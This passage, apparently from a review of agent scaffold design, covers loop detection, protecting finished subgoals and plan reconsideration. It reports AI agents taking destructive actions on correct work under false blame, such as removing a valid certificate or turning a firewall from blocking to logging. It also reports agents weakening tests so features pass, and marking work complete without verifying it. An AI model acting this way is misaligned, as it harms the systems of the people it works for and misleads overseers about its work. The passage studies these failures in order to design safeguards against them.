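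The revised version supplies the request, asks for that comparison, and exempts repeated builds and debugging that makes progress. It also runs the first check after 40 turns instead of 30, and later checks every 10 turns by default instead of every 3. Checking later and less often should reduce false alarms, though the developer gives no figures, but it also lets a real loop run longer. An agent that starts pursuing a hopeless idea at turn 10 can continue for 30 turns before the first check.

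### Thresholds in practice

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has one of the best documented detectors. It is on by default and can halt the run. The OpenHands documentation lists five patterns:

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Same action with the same result | 4 times |
| Same action ending in an error | 3 times |
| Agent sends messages without progress or a reply from the user | 3 messages |
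| Two action-result pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
| Input exceeds the context window | repeatedly (no number given) |

The detector checks only events since the user's last message. It ignores timestamps and ID numbers but compares the reasoning that accompanies each action, so a model that words its reasoning differently each time might repeat a command without triggering the detector.

Fan and colleagues set more lenient thresholds. Their scaffold sends one reminder after five identical calls in a row, whether or not they fail, and ends the run only after eight identical failing calls. They used the same detector in every experiment, so their results don't show whether it helped. Some frameworks let developers choose the thresholds. An example on PraisonAI's *doom loop detection* documentation page sets a warning at five identical calls and a block at ten.

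In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared thresholds for interrupting a repeated action. Their agent runs on Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. When Jev is about to repeat an action in the same observed situation, the scaffold can hand the next two choices to a large language model. They tried this after Jev had already executed the action once, twice or three times, on 20 tasks in each of three text games. Waiting for two executions instead of one left success unchanged and reduced requests to the large model from 1,006 to 833. Waiting for three raised requests to 975, perhaps because the agent had got into more trouble by then. Success also fell, by one task in each of two games and by four in the third, but these differences are small, so the best threshold remains uncertain.

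How strongly repetition predicts failure also depends on the agent and the task. In MapReader, a game of finding and fetching objects, Jev on its own solved all 36 tasks in which it never took the same action three times in the same situation, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did. In contrast, most of Li and colleagues' coding runs with a repeated error succeeded. A threshold that works for a simple game may therefore raise far too many alarms in software work.

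### Falling entropy as an early warning

All these detectors wait until the agent has repeated itself. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, looked for a sign that comes earlier. They measured the entropy of the agent's actions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options and low when it strongly favours one:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

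For two equally likely options, *H* is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99%, *H* is 0.08 bits.

Duan and colleagues estimated entropy from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. In runs that ended in a loop, entropy drifted away from its usual level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. Their detector uses a rank test, the Mann–Whitney U test, to compare a window of recent entropy values with values from runs without loops.

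Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, cut the share of Klear-8B-SFT runs with loops from 26.7% to 22.9%, and summarising the history cut it to 24.5%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the share fell from 13.7% to 8.2% with the higher temperature and to 9.6% with summaries. For strong models, summaries preserved task success better than the higher temperature did.

These results are preliminary. Entropy should also fall when an agent is competently doing routine work, so a scaffold that acted on every drop might disturb good runs. This method would probably miss an agent that wavers between two equally attractive libraries, because its entropy would be high when it chooses. The scaffold also needs access to the model's token probabilities.

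### Warning, blocking and handing over

A warning is the least disruptive response to a loop. It adds only a sentence or two to the agent's input, and a false alarm does little damage because the agent can ignore it. But the agent can also ignore a justified warning. Lee and Choi gave warnings to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a fairly small model operating a desktop computer. After a warning, it repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. Warnings raised its success rate only from 35.3% to 37.0%.

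In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a package of warnings about stalled work, a rule for shortening old tool results, and safeguards for commands. With a very small context window, the package raised solved issues from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a large window, the agent solved 101 issues with the package and 102 without it. Lewis did not test the warnings separately, but this pattern suggests that most of the gain came from shortening the tool results.

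Blocking a repeated action makes the agent do something else, but not necessarily something useful. Yu and colleagues had the scaffold either take Jev's next-best action or remove the repeated action from the list and ask Jev again. On MapReader, both versions cut excess repetitions from 5,462 to about 40 and raised success from 39% to 62%. The agent also needed help choosing a better action. Letting a large language model take over for two actions raised success to between 97% and 100%, depending on the model, even though more repetitions remained (282 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash).

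The timing of the takeover also mattered. Success on MapReader was 99% when the large model (GLM-5.3 in this test) took over after a loop, but 74% when it took over at random moments for about the same number of actions. The random version returned control after one action instead of two, which may explain part of the gap.

Handing over to a stronger model costs more than blocking. A MapReader task cost about 18 cents with GPT-6 Astra as the helper, compared with 0.6 cents for Jev alone and 46 cents for GPT-6 Astra alone. Handing over also can't undo damage done before the loop. In a cooking game where the agent can ruin an ingredient, GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games by itself but only 83 when it helped Jev, and Jev had made an irreversible mistake in each of the 17 losses. Many coding agents already run on the strongest model available to them, so they can hand over only to a person.

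Lee and Choi found a way to get an alternative with fewer resources. When the agent is in a loop, their scaffold prompts the same model for four possible actions, discards those that would continue the loop, and has the model choose among the rest. With Qwen3-VL-8B, for which they used only this remedy, success rose from 32.8% to 34.8%. The method works only if the model can propose an action that breaks the loop, and in 8.4% of cases all four proposals were the same.

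### Changing what the agent reads

An agent's history can keep a loop going. When a call fails, scaffolds normally add the call and the error message to the input so that the model can learn from the mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that this made all of them more likely to write the same call again. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it.

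Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. This still produced 83% of the effect. So the effect came mainly from the models copying text from their input, and a clearer error message made almost no difference. A second failure of the same call made a further repeat much more likely, which is an argument for intervening early.

In a further test, Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 simulated office tasks under six treatments of failed calls:

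| Treatment | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also instruct the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keep the call, but prevent the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
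| Replace the call and prevent the model from writing it again | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Delete the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed step was by far the worst way to stop repetition. It gave the model the same input again, and because the model always chose its most probable next token, it made the same mistake. The effect would be weaker with some randomness in its choices. A scaffold that rolls the agent back to an earlier state should therefore add something new to the input, such as a note about what failed.

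Blocking exact repeats of a call stopped most of the repetition but solved no additional tasks. In one run, the model repeated the faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument, so a detector that looks for identical calls would have missed it. Telling the model not to repeat calls raised the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14, but its effect on repetition could be due to chance.

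Larger models copied less in Gumaan's tests, and the result may not hold for the models that run most coding agents today. Still, replacing a failed call with a short description has almost no downside as long as the agent doesn't need to see exactly what it wrote.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a study of a robot working on a mechanical puzzle, also suggests that varying the input can help. Success was lower where more trials contained loops (*r* = −0.69). Gumaan notes that degrading the robot's observations raised its success by a factor of up to 2.85, and that the researchers traced this to fewer loops.

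### Stopping the run or asking a person

Stopping an agent saves money if it would have failed anyway, but stopping it after a false alarm wastes the whole run. Li and colleagues tested their combination of error check, model judge, redirection and stopping without the other parts of their system. In Claude Code, this combination reduced the cost per task by 7.1% for Sonnet 5 and 5.4% for Opus 4.8. Success rose from 74.7% to 76.2% for Sonnet and fell from 74.0% to 72.6% for Opus. For strong models, a careful detector seems to save a little money without changing success much.

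A cruder detector can stop an agent that isn't stuck in a loop. A user of the code editor Cursor describes such a case in *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*. The user had asked for an internet address in binary. The detector mistook a long run of zeros in the address for a loop and cut off the answer.

Asking a person for help preserves the agent's work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving the agent's state first, so that someone can decide how to continue. This takes up the person's time, and an agent that works overnight may wait for hours. Rolling back to an earlier state is quicker but discards any good work done since then.

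### Waiting for a job and rerunning a flaky test

Suppose an agent starts a two-hour job and checks its status every minute, making the same call and perhaps getting the answer "pending" each time. OpenHands could halt this agent at the fourth check. Fan and colleagues' scaffold would send one reminder but let the run continue because the calls succeed. If the status included the current time, a detector that compares results would raise no alarm, even if the job had crashed hours ago. A better solution is to give the agent a tool that waits until the job ends or a time limit passes, so that it needs only one call.

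A flaky test sometimes fails even though the program is correct. If each run independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of three failures in a row is 12.5%, and the chance of eight is 0.4%. A limit of three would therefore stop many agents that only needed another try. But if the disk is read-only, retrying a write won't help. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes such persistent barriers from passing faults, such as a Git command that fails once and then works. An agent that meets a persistent barrier should check for a way around it and then report that it needs outside help. A scaffold could allow perhaps one retry for a missing permission and several for a network timeout or a test known to be flaky.

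### Slow alternation between two designs

Between steps 18 and 64, the agent in the library example makes dozens of unrelated calls, so a detector that examines only the last ten steps cannot find the return to A. Lee and Choi acknowledge that their detector may miss long or irregular cycles. A hash of the library list would reveal the return if the scaffold keeps old hashes outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove them.

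An agent that had forgotten the font error and one that had just learned that a new version of A fixes it would both produce the sequence A, B, A and trigger the same alarm. If the scaffold responded by forbidding further changes, the alarm threshold would determine which library the agent kept. The agent would keep A if the alarm came at the third choice and B if it came at the fourth.

When the alarm fires, the scaffold should therefore show the agent the log entry for library B and have it run the command recorded there. If the sample report now prints correctly in A, the agent may be right to return to A, although a simple loop detector would count this as a repetition.

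## Protecting finished work from being reopened

A loop detector can react only after the agent has gone back to library A. A scaffold can act earlier if it records which parts of the task are finished and requires the agent to give a reason before changing them. But some finished parts are wrong, and a rule that protects finished work will protect those too.

### Closing a subgoal

In the library example, the agent closed its choice of library A before testing it with Cyrillic names, so protecting that item would have protected a mistake. A scaffold should therefore protect only work that has passed a check, and the procedure starts before the work does:

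1. Define "finished". Before the agent begins a subgoal, the agent or the user writes down a closing condition that code can test. For the library, it could be that `make sample-report` runs without a font error on data that include Cyrillic names.
2. Check it. The scaffold runs the test itself and doesn't rely on the model's word.
3. Close the subgoal. If the test passes, the scaffold changes the status and saves the files that passed, along with the test's output.
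4. State what may reopen it. These conditions belong in the "Revisit if" field of the decision log, and a failure of the closing test should always be among them.

The scaffold should rerun a subgoal's closing tests after later changes. If one fails, something has broken, and the scaffold can reopen the subgoal without a model's judgment. Tests can't check some conditions, such as whether a report reads well. A person or a second model has to judge those, and subgoals closed that way should get less protection from being reopened.

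The check is only as good as the condition. With sample data in Latin script alone, the scaffold would have defended library A.

### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's harness for projects that take many sessions uses closing conditions of this kind. Each feature on its list has a description, testing steps, and a field named "passes" that starts as false. Anthropic had found that agents often marked a feature complete after testing parts of the code, when it did not work in the user interface. The coding agent therefore has to try each feature in a browser before it changes the field to true.

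The agent may edit only the list's "passes" field, according to a summary on the website *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*. The list is in JSON, a strict data format that resists casual edits better than ordinary formatted text. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, quotes the instruction that "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Without this rule, an agent could get a feature to pass by weakening its test.

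This protects the tests but not the features, since the agent can still rewrite code that passes. It also depends on the model obeying an instruction. A scaffold could enforce that instruction by comparing the list before and after each step and restoring it if anything except "passes" has changed. But then a wrong test from the first session would be permanent, so someone other than the coding agent would need a way to correct it. In a later harness, Anthropic gave planning, building and evaluation to three separate agents, so the builder no longer has to judge its own work.

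How much checking an agent needs also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early when it detected that its context limit was near, and warns that rules built around such weaknesses can go out of date as models improve.

### Four rules for reopening

An absolute ban rejects every change to a closed subgoal. A limit allows each subgoal to be reopened up to a fixed number of times, for any reason. An evidence rule instructs the model to reopen a subgoal only when it has new evidence, but the model decides what counts as new evidence. With a gate, code makes that decision instead.

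The table shows what each would do if the scaffold had closed the choice of library at step 6, with A.

| Rule | Step 12: A fails on the Cyrillic font | Step 64: B's tables are clumsy | Later: the user needs forms that only A can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | keeps A, wrongly | still has A | still has A |
| One reopening | switches to B | keeps B | keeps B without considering A |
| Evidence rule | switches to B | keeps B if the model obeys | reconsiders |
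| Gate | switches to B | keeps B | reconsiders if the gate accepts new requests |

Allowing two reopenings would make things worse. The agent would use the second one to go back to A at step 64 and could not return to B when the font error came back. The library it kept would depend on timing, as it would with a loop alarm that forbids further changes.

A gate could work like this:

```
may_reopen(subgoal, evidence):
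    if the closing test now fails:           allow
    if the user has changed the request:     allow
    if evidence is a new test that fails
       on the closed version:                allow
    otherwise: reject and show the log entry
```

The words "on the closed version" matter because an agent may test something else. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), OpenAI's Codex agent reviewed 300 short programs and could run code. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own rewrite and then ran only the rewrite. A rewrite that works does not show that the original was broken. A new test can also expect the wrong answer, so the agent should cite the requirement behind the test.

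The gate must also distinguish actions that reopen a subgoal from those that don't. If it blocked every edit to the export code once that item was closed, the agent could never add the long table. For ordinary code, it is better to allow the edit, run all the closing tests, and discard the change if one fails. The gate must instead check irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, before they run.

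### A bound on the number of closings

A limit on reopenings does provide one guarantee. If a fixed list has *k* subgoals and the agent can reopen each at most *r* times, it can close subgoals at most

*k*(*r* + 1)

times in total. To prove this, take any one subgoal. It is open at the start, which allows one closing. After that, the agent can close it again only if it has reopened it in between. With at most *r* reopenings, the subgoal has at most *r* + 1 closings, and adding these up over *k* subgoals gives the bound. With eight subgoals and one reopening each, the agent can close subgoals at most 16 times.

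The scaffold must do the counting, and the list must stay fixed. If the agent could delete an item and add it back under another name, it would get a new allowance each time.

The bound does not limit the time the agent spends within a subgoal, so an agent could work on the first one forever. If the scaffold also ends each attempt after *s* steps, and the agent works on one subgoal at a time, the whole task takes at most *k*(*r* + 1)*s* steps. For the eight subgoals and *s* = 50, that is 800 steps. The bound also does not guarantee correctness, since all 16 closings could be wrong.

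Reopening one subgoal can also reopen others that depend on it. Replacing the library reopens the export code, the tests and the installation script, even though they may have had no faults. If each reopening counts against that subgoal's own allowance, one mistake exhausts four allowances. The scaffold could instead count only the reopening that caused the others. There can be *kr* such reopenings, each affecting up to *k* subgoals, so the bound rises to *k* + *k*²*r*, or 72 in the example.

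### Correct work under false accusation

CAVE-Bench, from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents leave correct work alone when someone blames that work for a problem it did not cause. Its 365 tasks cover six areas: coding, web services, social media and chat, files, software deployment, and financial transactions. In 172 tasks, the agent takes over correct work along with records that explain it. In the other 193, the agent first does the work itself, and the researchers count only the runs in which it does that work correctly.

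The agent then encounters a false accusation about the finished work, with no remedy specified, in a message, a document, the project's instructions or its own old notes. The files support the existing work, but the agent can't access the fact that would settle the dispute, which might be on another company's dashboard, for example. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

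In one task, an infrastructure manager blames an approved security certificate for a mismatch on a website. GPT-5.6-Sol found that the certificate had no replacement and that removing it would disable encrypted connections, but removed it anyway. To measure harm, the researchers replay a fixed set of events on the system as the agent left it. In this task, the events are 60 encrypted connections, which all succeed with the certificate and all fail without it. A run counts as damaging if at least one event fails.

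The researchers tested 14 models in Claude Code. The table gives the share of runs in which each model at least partly accepted the blame, and the share in which it damaged the work.

| Model | Accepted blame | Damaged work | Damaged inherited work | Damaged its own new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 8.7% | 17.6% | 7.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
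| GLM-5.2 | 7.9% | 21.8% | 16.3% | 30.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% | 16.9% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% | 18.1% | 35.6% |
| Hy3 | 17.0% | 30.7% | 28.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 29.2% | 37.7% | 37.8% | 37.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% | 44.8% | 51.3% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 44.3% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 46.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 58.3% | 54.3% | 58.7% | 50.3% |
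| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% | 69.6% | 51.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.06% | 62.8% | 57.5% |

Even the models that did the least damage did some, often despite citing the evidence for the existing work. Sonnet 5 cited this evidence in 93% of its runs, but it damaged the work in 8% of those. It had cited the evidence in 59% of all its damaging runs. Evidently, showing an agent the reason for a decision does not always make it act on that reason.

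Nine of the models damaged their own new work more often than inherited work. The written records that came with the inherited work may have helped, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the new and inherited work consisted of different tasks.

Goal loops, a scaffold feature that sends the agent back to work until a stated goal is met, were among the most harmful conditions. In tasks with a goal loop, an average of 36.80% of the replayed events failed, compared with 12.12% in tasks where the doubt came up late in a long session. This comparison isn't controlled either. In the paper's examples of long sessions, the doubt usually comes from old notes, and the agent's own notes generally did little harm.

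In one case, a goal loop led Hy3 to reverse a sound decision. A firewall rule was blocking a known attack on an orders database, and a manager blamed the rule for failed checkouts. Hy3 first kept the rule because it had no access to the log that would show whether the rule was at fault. The loop rejected this outcome each time because the checkout problem remained unsolved. Without any new evidence, Hy3 eventually set the rule to record attacks instead of blocking them, and all ten attacks in the replay reached the database. A goal loop should therefore accept "waiting for evidence" as a valid reason to stop.

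### Three safeguards

Mao and colleagues tried three safeguards with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, running each model in four harnesses.

The evidence rule is a prompt instruction that requires the agent to present new evidence from the workspace, which others can check, before it reverses, deletes or rolls back verified work. The gate intercepts these actions in code and holds them until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms the action a second time. The third safeguard switches on the same gate only when the recent transcript shows signs that the agent is accepting false blame or disregarding evidence.

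| Safeguard | Accepted blame | Damaged work | Average share of events that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 41.89% | 34.38% |
| Evidence rule | 17.26% | 13.15% | 11.38% |
| Gate | 23.11% | 11.91% | 9.56% |
| Gate switched on by warning signs | 18.53% | 10.82% | 8.88% |

All three safeguards prevented more than two thirds of the damaging runs, and the differences between them are too small to show which is best. Each was the best in two or three of the eight combinations of model and harness. The evidence rule was the least predictable. It cut damage to 5.1% for MiniMax-M3 in Claude Code, but only to 31.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex, where the ordinary gate cut it to 16.7%. The third safeguard may work less well elsewhere, because the failures that trigger it are the same ones the benchmark measures.

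### The unmeasured cost of refused corrections

Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, in both the main experiments and the appendix. The paper says only that the design could be extended to justified accusations. The benchmark therefore measures needless reversals but not lock-in. A scaffold that forbade all changes to finished work would have prevented all the damage and looked like the best safeguard.

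The evidence rule would probably stop agents from reopening some work that should be reopened. Only evidence in the workspace counts under the rule, and in these tasks the deciding fact is elsewhere. If the provider's dashboard did show that the certificate was invalid, an agent following the rule would keep the certificate until someone brought the proof into the workspace.

Studies of question answering suggest that this drawback could be large. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions together with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim came from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. In half of the questions, the model had been wrong and the claim was right. Opus 5 was less likely than Sonnet 5 to adopt a claim, whether the claim was right or wrong.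 It adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

Shapira and colleagues also tried prompts that warned models against deferring to the user. These prompts made the models less responsive to both the user and trustworthy sources, though they did not mention trustworthy sources. The two effects were closely correlated (*r* = 0.87 for the frontier models). *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for methods that change the model's training or internal activity.

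It is unclear how far results about models' answers apply to their actions. Sonnet 5 gave in to users far more often than Opus 5 in the quiz but damaged less work in CAVE-Bench.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) points out that most studies of models under challenge count the correct answers that the models abandon. The paper also counts the wrong answers that they correct. It concludes that a gate on changing answers can be no better than the model's ability to tell when its answers are right. A gate that runs a test avoids this limit if a suitable test exists.

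*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents investigate true and false complaints about computer networks. In 80 cases the complaint accurately described a real fault, and in 72 the network was healthy. The agents did well on the real faults, but reported a fault in up to 24% of the healthy networks (11% for Claude Code). Vague complaints misled them more than confident ones that named something they could check. A scaffold could therefore prompt whoever raises a complaint to name a failing command, a device or an address. The agents only made diagnoses, so the benchmark does not show how well a rule for reopening finished work would perform. A test with a similar mix of true and false complaints about closed subgoals would show that.

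### When a warning is enough

A user, a monitoring tool or a reviewing model may warn that finished work is wrong. Whether to act on the warning depends on how often such warnings are right, and on how much harm is done by reopening correct work or by leaving an error in place.

Suppose that 10% of closed decisions are wrong, and that a warning appears for 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 decisions, 100 are wrong, and 80 of these produce a warning. So do 180 of the 900 sound ones. The chance that a decision with a warning is wrong is therefore

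80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

Without a warning, it is 20 out of 740, or 2.7%.

If leaving an error in place causes a loss of 10 and reopening a decision causes a loss of 2, reopening is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2/10, or 20%. The agent should reopen the decision when there is a warning and otherwise keep it. The average loss per decision is 0.72 under this policy, 1 if the agent never reopens decisions, and 2 if it always does.

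The calculation assumes that the rates are known, that reopening always repairs an error, and that it never harms a sound decision. It also counts each warning once, so repeating a complaint more forcefully does not raise the 31% unless the manager adds new information.

The assumption that reopening does no harm is doubtful. Farrag had six models review short programs and propose a fix for each one they rejected. For rejected programs that Farrag still classed as correct after a search for hidden faults, 28.9% of the fixes failed the tests or did not run. Suppose that needless reopenings do damage at that rate, and that each broken decision costs 10. Reopening on a warning then costs

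2 + 0.69 × 0.289 × 10 ≈ 4.0,

while keeping the decision costs 0.31 × 10 ≈ 3.1. Keeping it is now better. A scaffold can avoid much of this harm by running the closing tests after the change and restoring the saved version if they fail.

Real warnings vary in quality. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently reject correct programs, especially when the prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix. When Farrag repeated the experiment with newer models and the same scoring, they rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 60.7% in the original study. Some of those programs contained real faults, and the rate fell to 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels.

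If 10% of programs are faulty, this means that a warning from the newer models has a 65.3% chance of indicating a real fault, or 40.8% with a less thorough correction of the labels. Both are above the 20% threshold. These were short programs with written requirements, though, and a reviewer of a large project will probably be less accurate.

Work that has passed a good closing test should also be wrong less than 10% of the time, and the better the test, the stronger the evidence an agent needs to reopen the work. If only 2% of closed decisions are wrong, a decision flagged by the warning in the first example has only a 7.5% chance of being wrong, and the agent should keep it.

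Often the agent can test the decision before choosing whether to reopen it. After a warning, it runs the test and reopens the decision only if the test finds an error. If the test is reliable and adds a loss of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.31 × 2, or about 0.8, compared with 2 for reopening without testing. In the library example, `make sample-report` is such a test.

### Lifting a ban for a clearly better result

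Tabu search, an optimisation method that Fred Glover described in 1986, combines a ban with a useful exception. It improves a solution, such as a delivery route, through a series of small changes. Sometimes it accepts a worse one to get out of a dead end. To avoid going straight back, it temporarily bans moves that would undo recent changes.

Such a ban can also block a good move. *On the Value of Aspiration Criteria in Tabu Search* describes the most common exception, which lifts the ban if the move leads to a better solution than any found so far. The second most common choice appears to be allowing no exceptions, although Glover had already noted that other rules produced better solutions.

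An agent's scaffold could similarly ban a return to library A but let the agent try A in a separate copy of the project. The ban would end if the version with A passed every closing test that the version with B passes, and at least one that B fails. At step 64, A still cannot print the Cyrillic names, so the ban stands. If the user later asks for forms, the scaffold adds a test for them, which B fails. A new version of A that can print the names and make the forms would then replace B. If A could make the forms but still not print the names, neither library would be clearly better, and the user would have to choose.

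This exception also prevents endless switching, so the agent doesn't need a fixed limit on switches. Each switch adds at least one passed test and loses none, so if the *m* tests stay the same and give consistent results, the agent can switch at most *m* times. Tabu search has the advantage of a numerical score for every solution, while an agent has only its tests. Improvements that the tests don't measure, such as making the code easier to maintain, can never lift the ban.

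## Choosing when the agent should reconsider its plan

A gate on finished work controls whether the agent may change that work. Most of a plan is unfinished, and for that part the scaffold also has to choose when the agent should reconsider. It can have the agent do so at every step, at fixed intervals, at the end of each subgoal, or when an observation contradicts an assumption in the plan. An agent that reconsiders too rarely keeps working on an obsolete plan, while reconsidering too often takes time and gives it more chances to abandon a good one.

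### Bold and cautious agents

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) examined how readily a software agent should reconsider its intentions, a question Bratman discusses for people. The experiments used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. Planning took time, and the world kept changing while the agent planned.

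Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones kept rechecking plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents could do better because they noticed sooner when a goal had disappeared. Longer planning times made boldness relatively more effective.

A small calculation shows how the two factors interact. Suppose that an agent reconsiders every *k* steps, that this takes as long as *p* ordinary steps, and that at each step there is a small chance *h* of the plan becoming obsolete. From then on, every step is wasted until the agent reconsiders. The average loss per step is roughly

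*p*/*k* + *hk*/2

which is smallest at *k* = √(2*p*/*h*). With *p* = 2 and *h* = 0.01, the agent should reconsider every 20 steps. If plans become obsolete four times as often, the best interval falls to 10 steps. If planning takes four times as long, it rises to 40.

The formula includes only the time spent reconsidering, but a language model may also talk itself out of a good plan. If this happens 10% of the times it reconsiders, and each needless reversal wastes 30 steps, then each reconsideration wastes an average of three more steps. The best interval in the first case then rises from 20 steps to about 32.

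### Planning at every step, every few steps or never

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe the same trade-off for language-model agents. The benefit of planning is the reward the agent can expect with a new plan minus what it can expect with the old one. Against this they set three costs:

*C* = *C*(tokens) + *C*(delay) + *C*(instability)

The last is the harm done by erratic changes of plan. They model it as *k* · *f* · (1 − *Q*), where *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans and *k* is a constant, so frequent planning does the most harm when the plans are poor. They count the tokens directly but don't calculate this harm. Delay has almost no effect in their experiments because the test environments pause while the agent plans.

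Researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B in two simulated worlds, with 100 random seeds in each. In one, the agent looks for a target in a network of points and sees only the connections near its position. The other is Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They told the agent to write a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. The agent did best in both worlds when it planned at an intermediate frequency.

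The researchers counted how often the agent in the network returned to the point it had occupied two steps earlier, the same A, B, A pattern as in the library example. Agents that planned at every step did this most, and agents that never planned also did it often. Dead ends in the network make some returns unavoidable, but they can't explain why the number depended on how often the agent planned.

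The table gives the results for Crafter, including those of a smaller model that the researchers trained to decide for itself when to plan.

| Model | Planning | Average reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no extra training | never | 0.343 | 560 |
| | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning only | never | 0.274 | 505 |
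| | when it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, examples first, then reinforcement learning | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| | when it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every fourth step and earned less. But the experiment also varied written reasoning, because an agent that never planned wrote only its next action. At each planning step, the prompt told the agent to make a plan, not to decide whether the old one was still valid. Much of the instability may come from that instruction.

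The best frequency also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network when it never planned or planned about once, at the start, perhaps because the task was easy for it. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B did sharply worse at Crafter the more often it planned.

When the researchers told models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never. Reinforcement learning worked better, but only after the small model had imitated 1,024 games in which a larger model planned every 2 to 12 steps. With reinforcement learning alone, the small model planned often and badly.

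When Paglieri and colleagues penalised the trained model for every token in its plans, it planned less and lost almost no reward. A model that knows a task well may need few written plans. Anthropic gave the same reason for withdrawing the task list from its newer models.

### Why updating at every step can still win

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *PilotRL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write a plan, follow it and update it after every action. They then varied how often it updated the plan in BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent moves through rooms and handles objects.

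| Plan updated | Score | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.2% | 15.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.6% | 18.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 53.3% | 24.5 |

The paper reports the score as task success, but the figure for updating at every step matches the BabyAI score in its main comparison, which also includes efficiency. The step counts still support the same conclusion, and the 15-point gap is large for a benchmark of 400 tasks.

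Training probably explains part of the disagreement. The PilotRL model was trained to update its plan at every step, so the slower schedules differed from what it had trained on. This training should also have improved its plans, and under Paglieri and colleagues' formula better plans make frequent planning less harmful. Raising plan quality from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the instability cost of planning at every step from 0.5*k* to 0.1*k*, the same as planning every fifth step at the lower quality.

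The two agents also did different things when they planned. PilotRL's update leaves the steps already taken as they are and revises only the later ones:

new step *i* = old step *i* if *i* ≤ *t*, otherwise a step the model may rewrite

where *t* is the number of steps taken so far. Its prompt likewise tells the model to modify the remaining steps "selectively". This is closer to correcting a plan than to writing a new one, so an update gives the model less opportunity to change direction.

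Crafter has monsters and changes faster than BabyAI, so Kinny and Georgeff's result doesn't explain the difference between them. How often an agent should reconsider depends on how quickly its plan goes out of date, and a detailed plan can go out of date quickly even when the world doesn't change. PilotRL's plans name an action for each numbered step, so one unexpected wall can make all the later steps wrong. A plan like "Find iron, then make a pickaxe" would still be right after many such surprises. An agent with a detailed plan therefore has to update it often, while an agent with a general plan can keep it for longer and choose individual actions as it goes.

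Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither varied the training, the level of detail and the frequency separately. It seems safer to let a model without special training revise the details freely but reconsider the main decisions much less often. In the library example, the agent can change the order of the tests at any step without reconsidering the choice of library B.

### Reconsidering at the end of a subgoal

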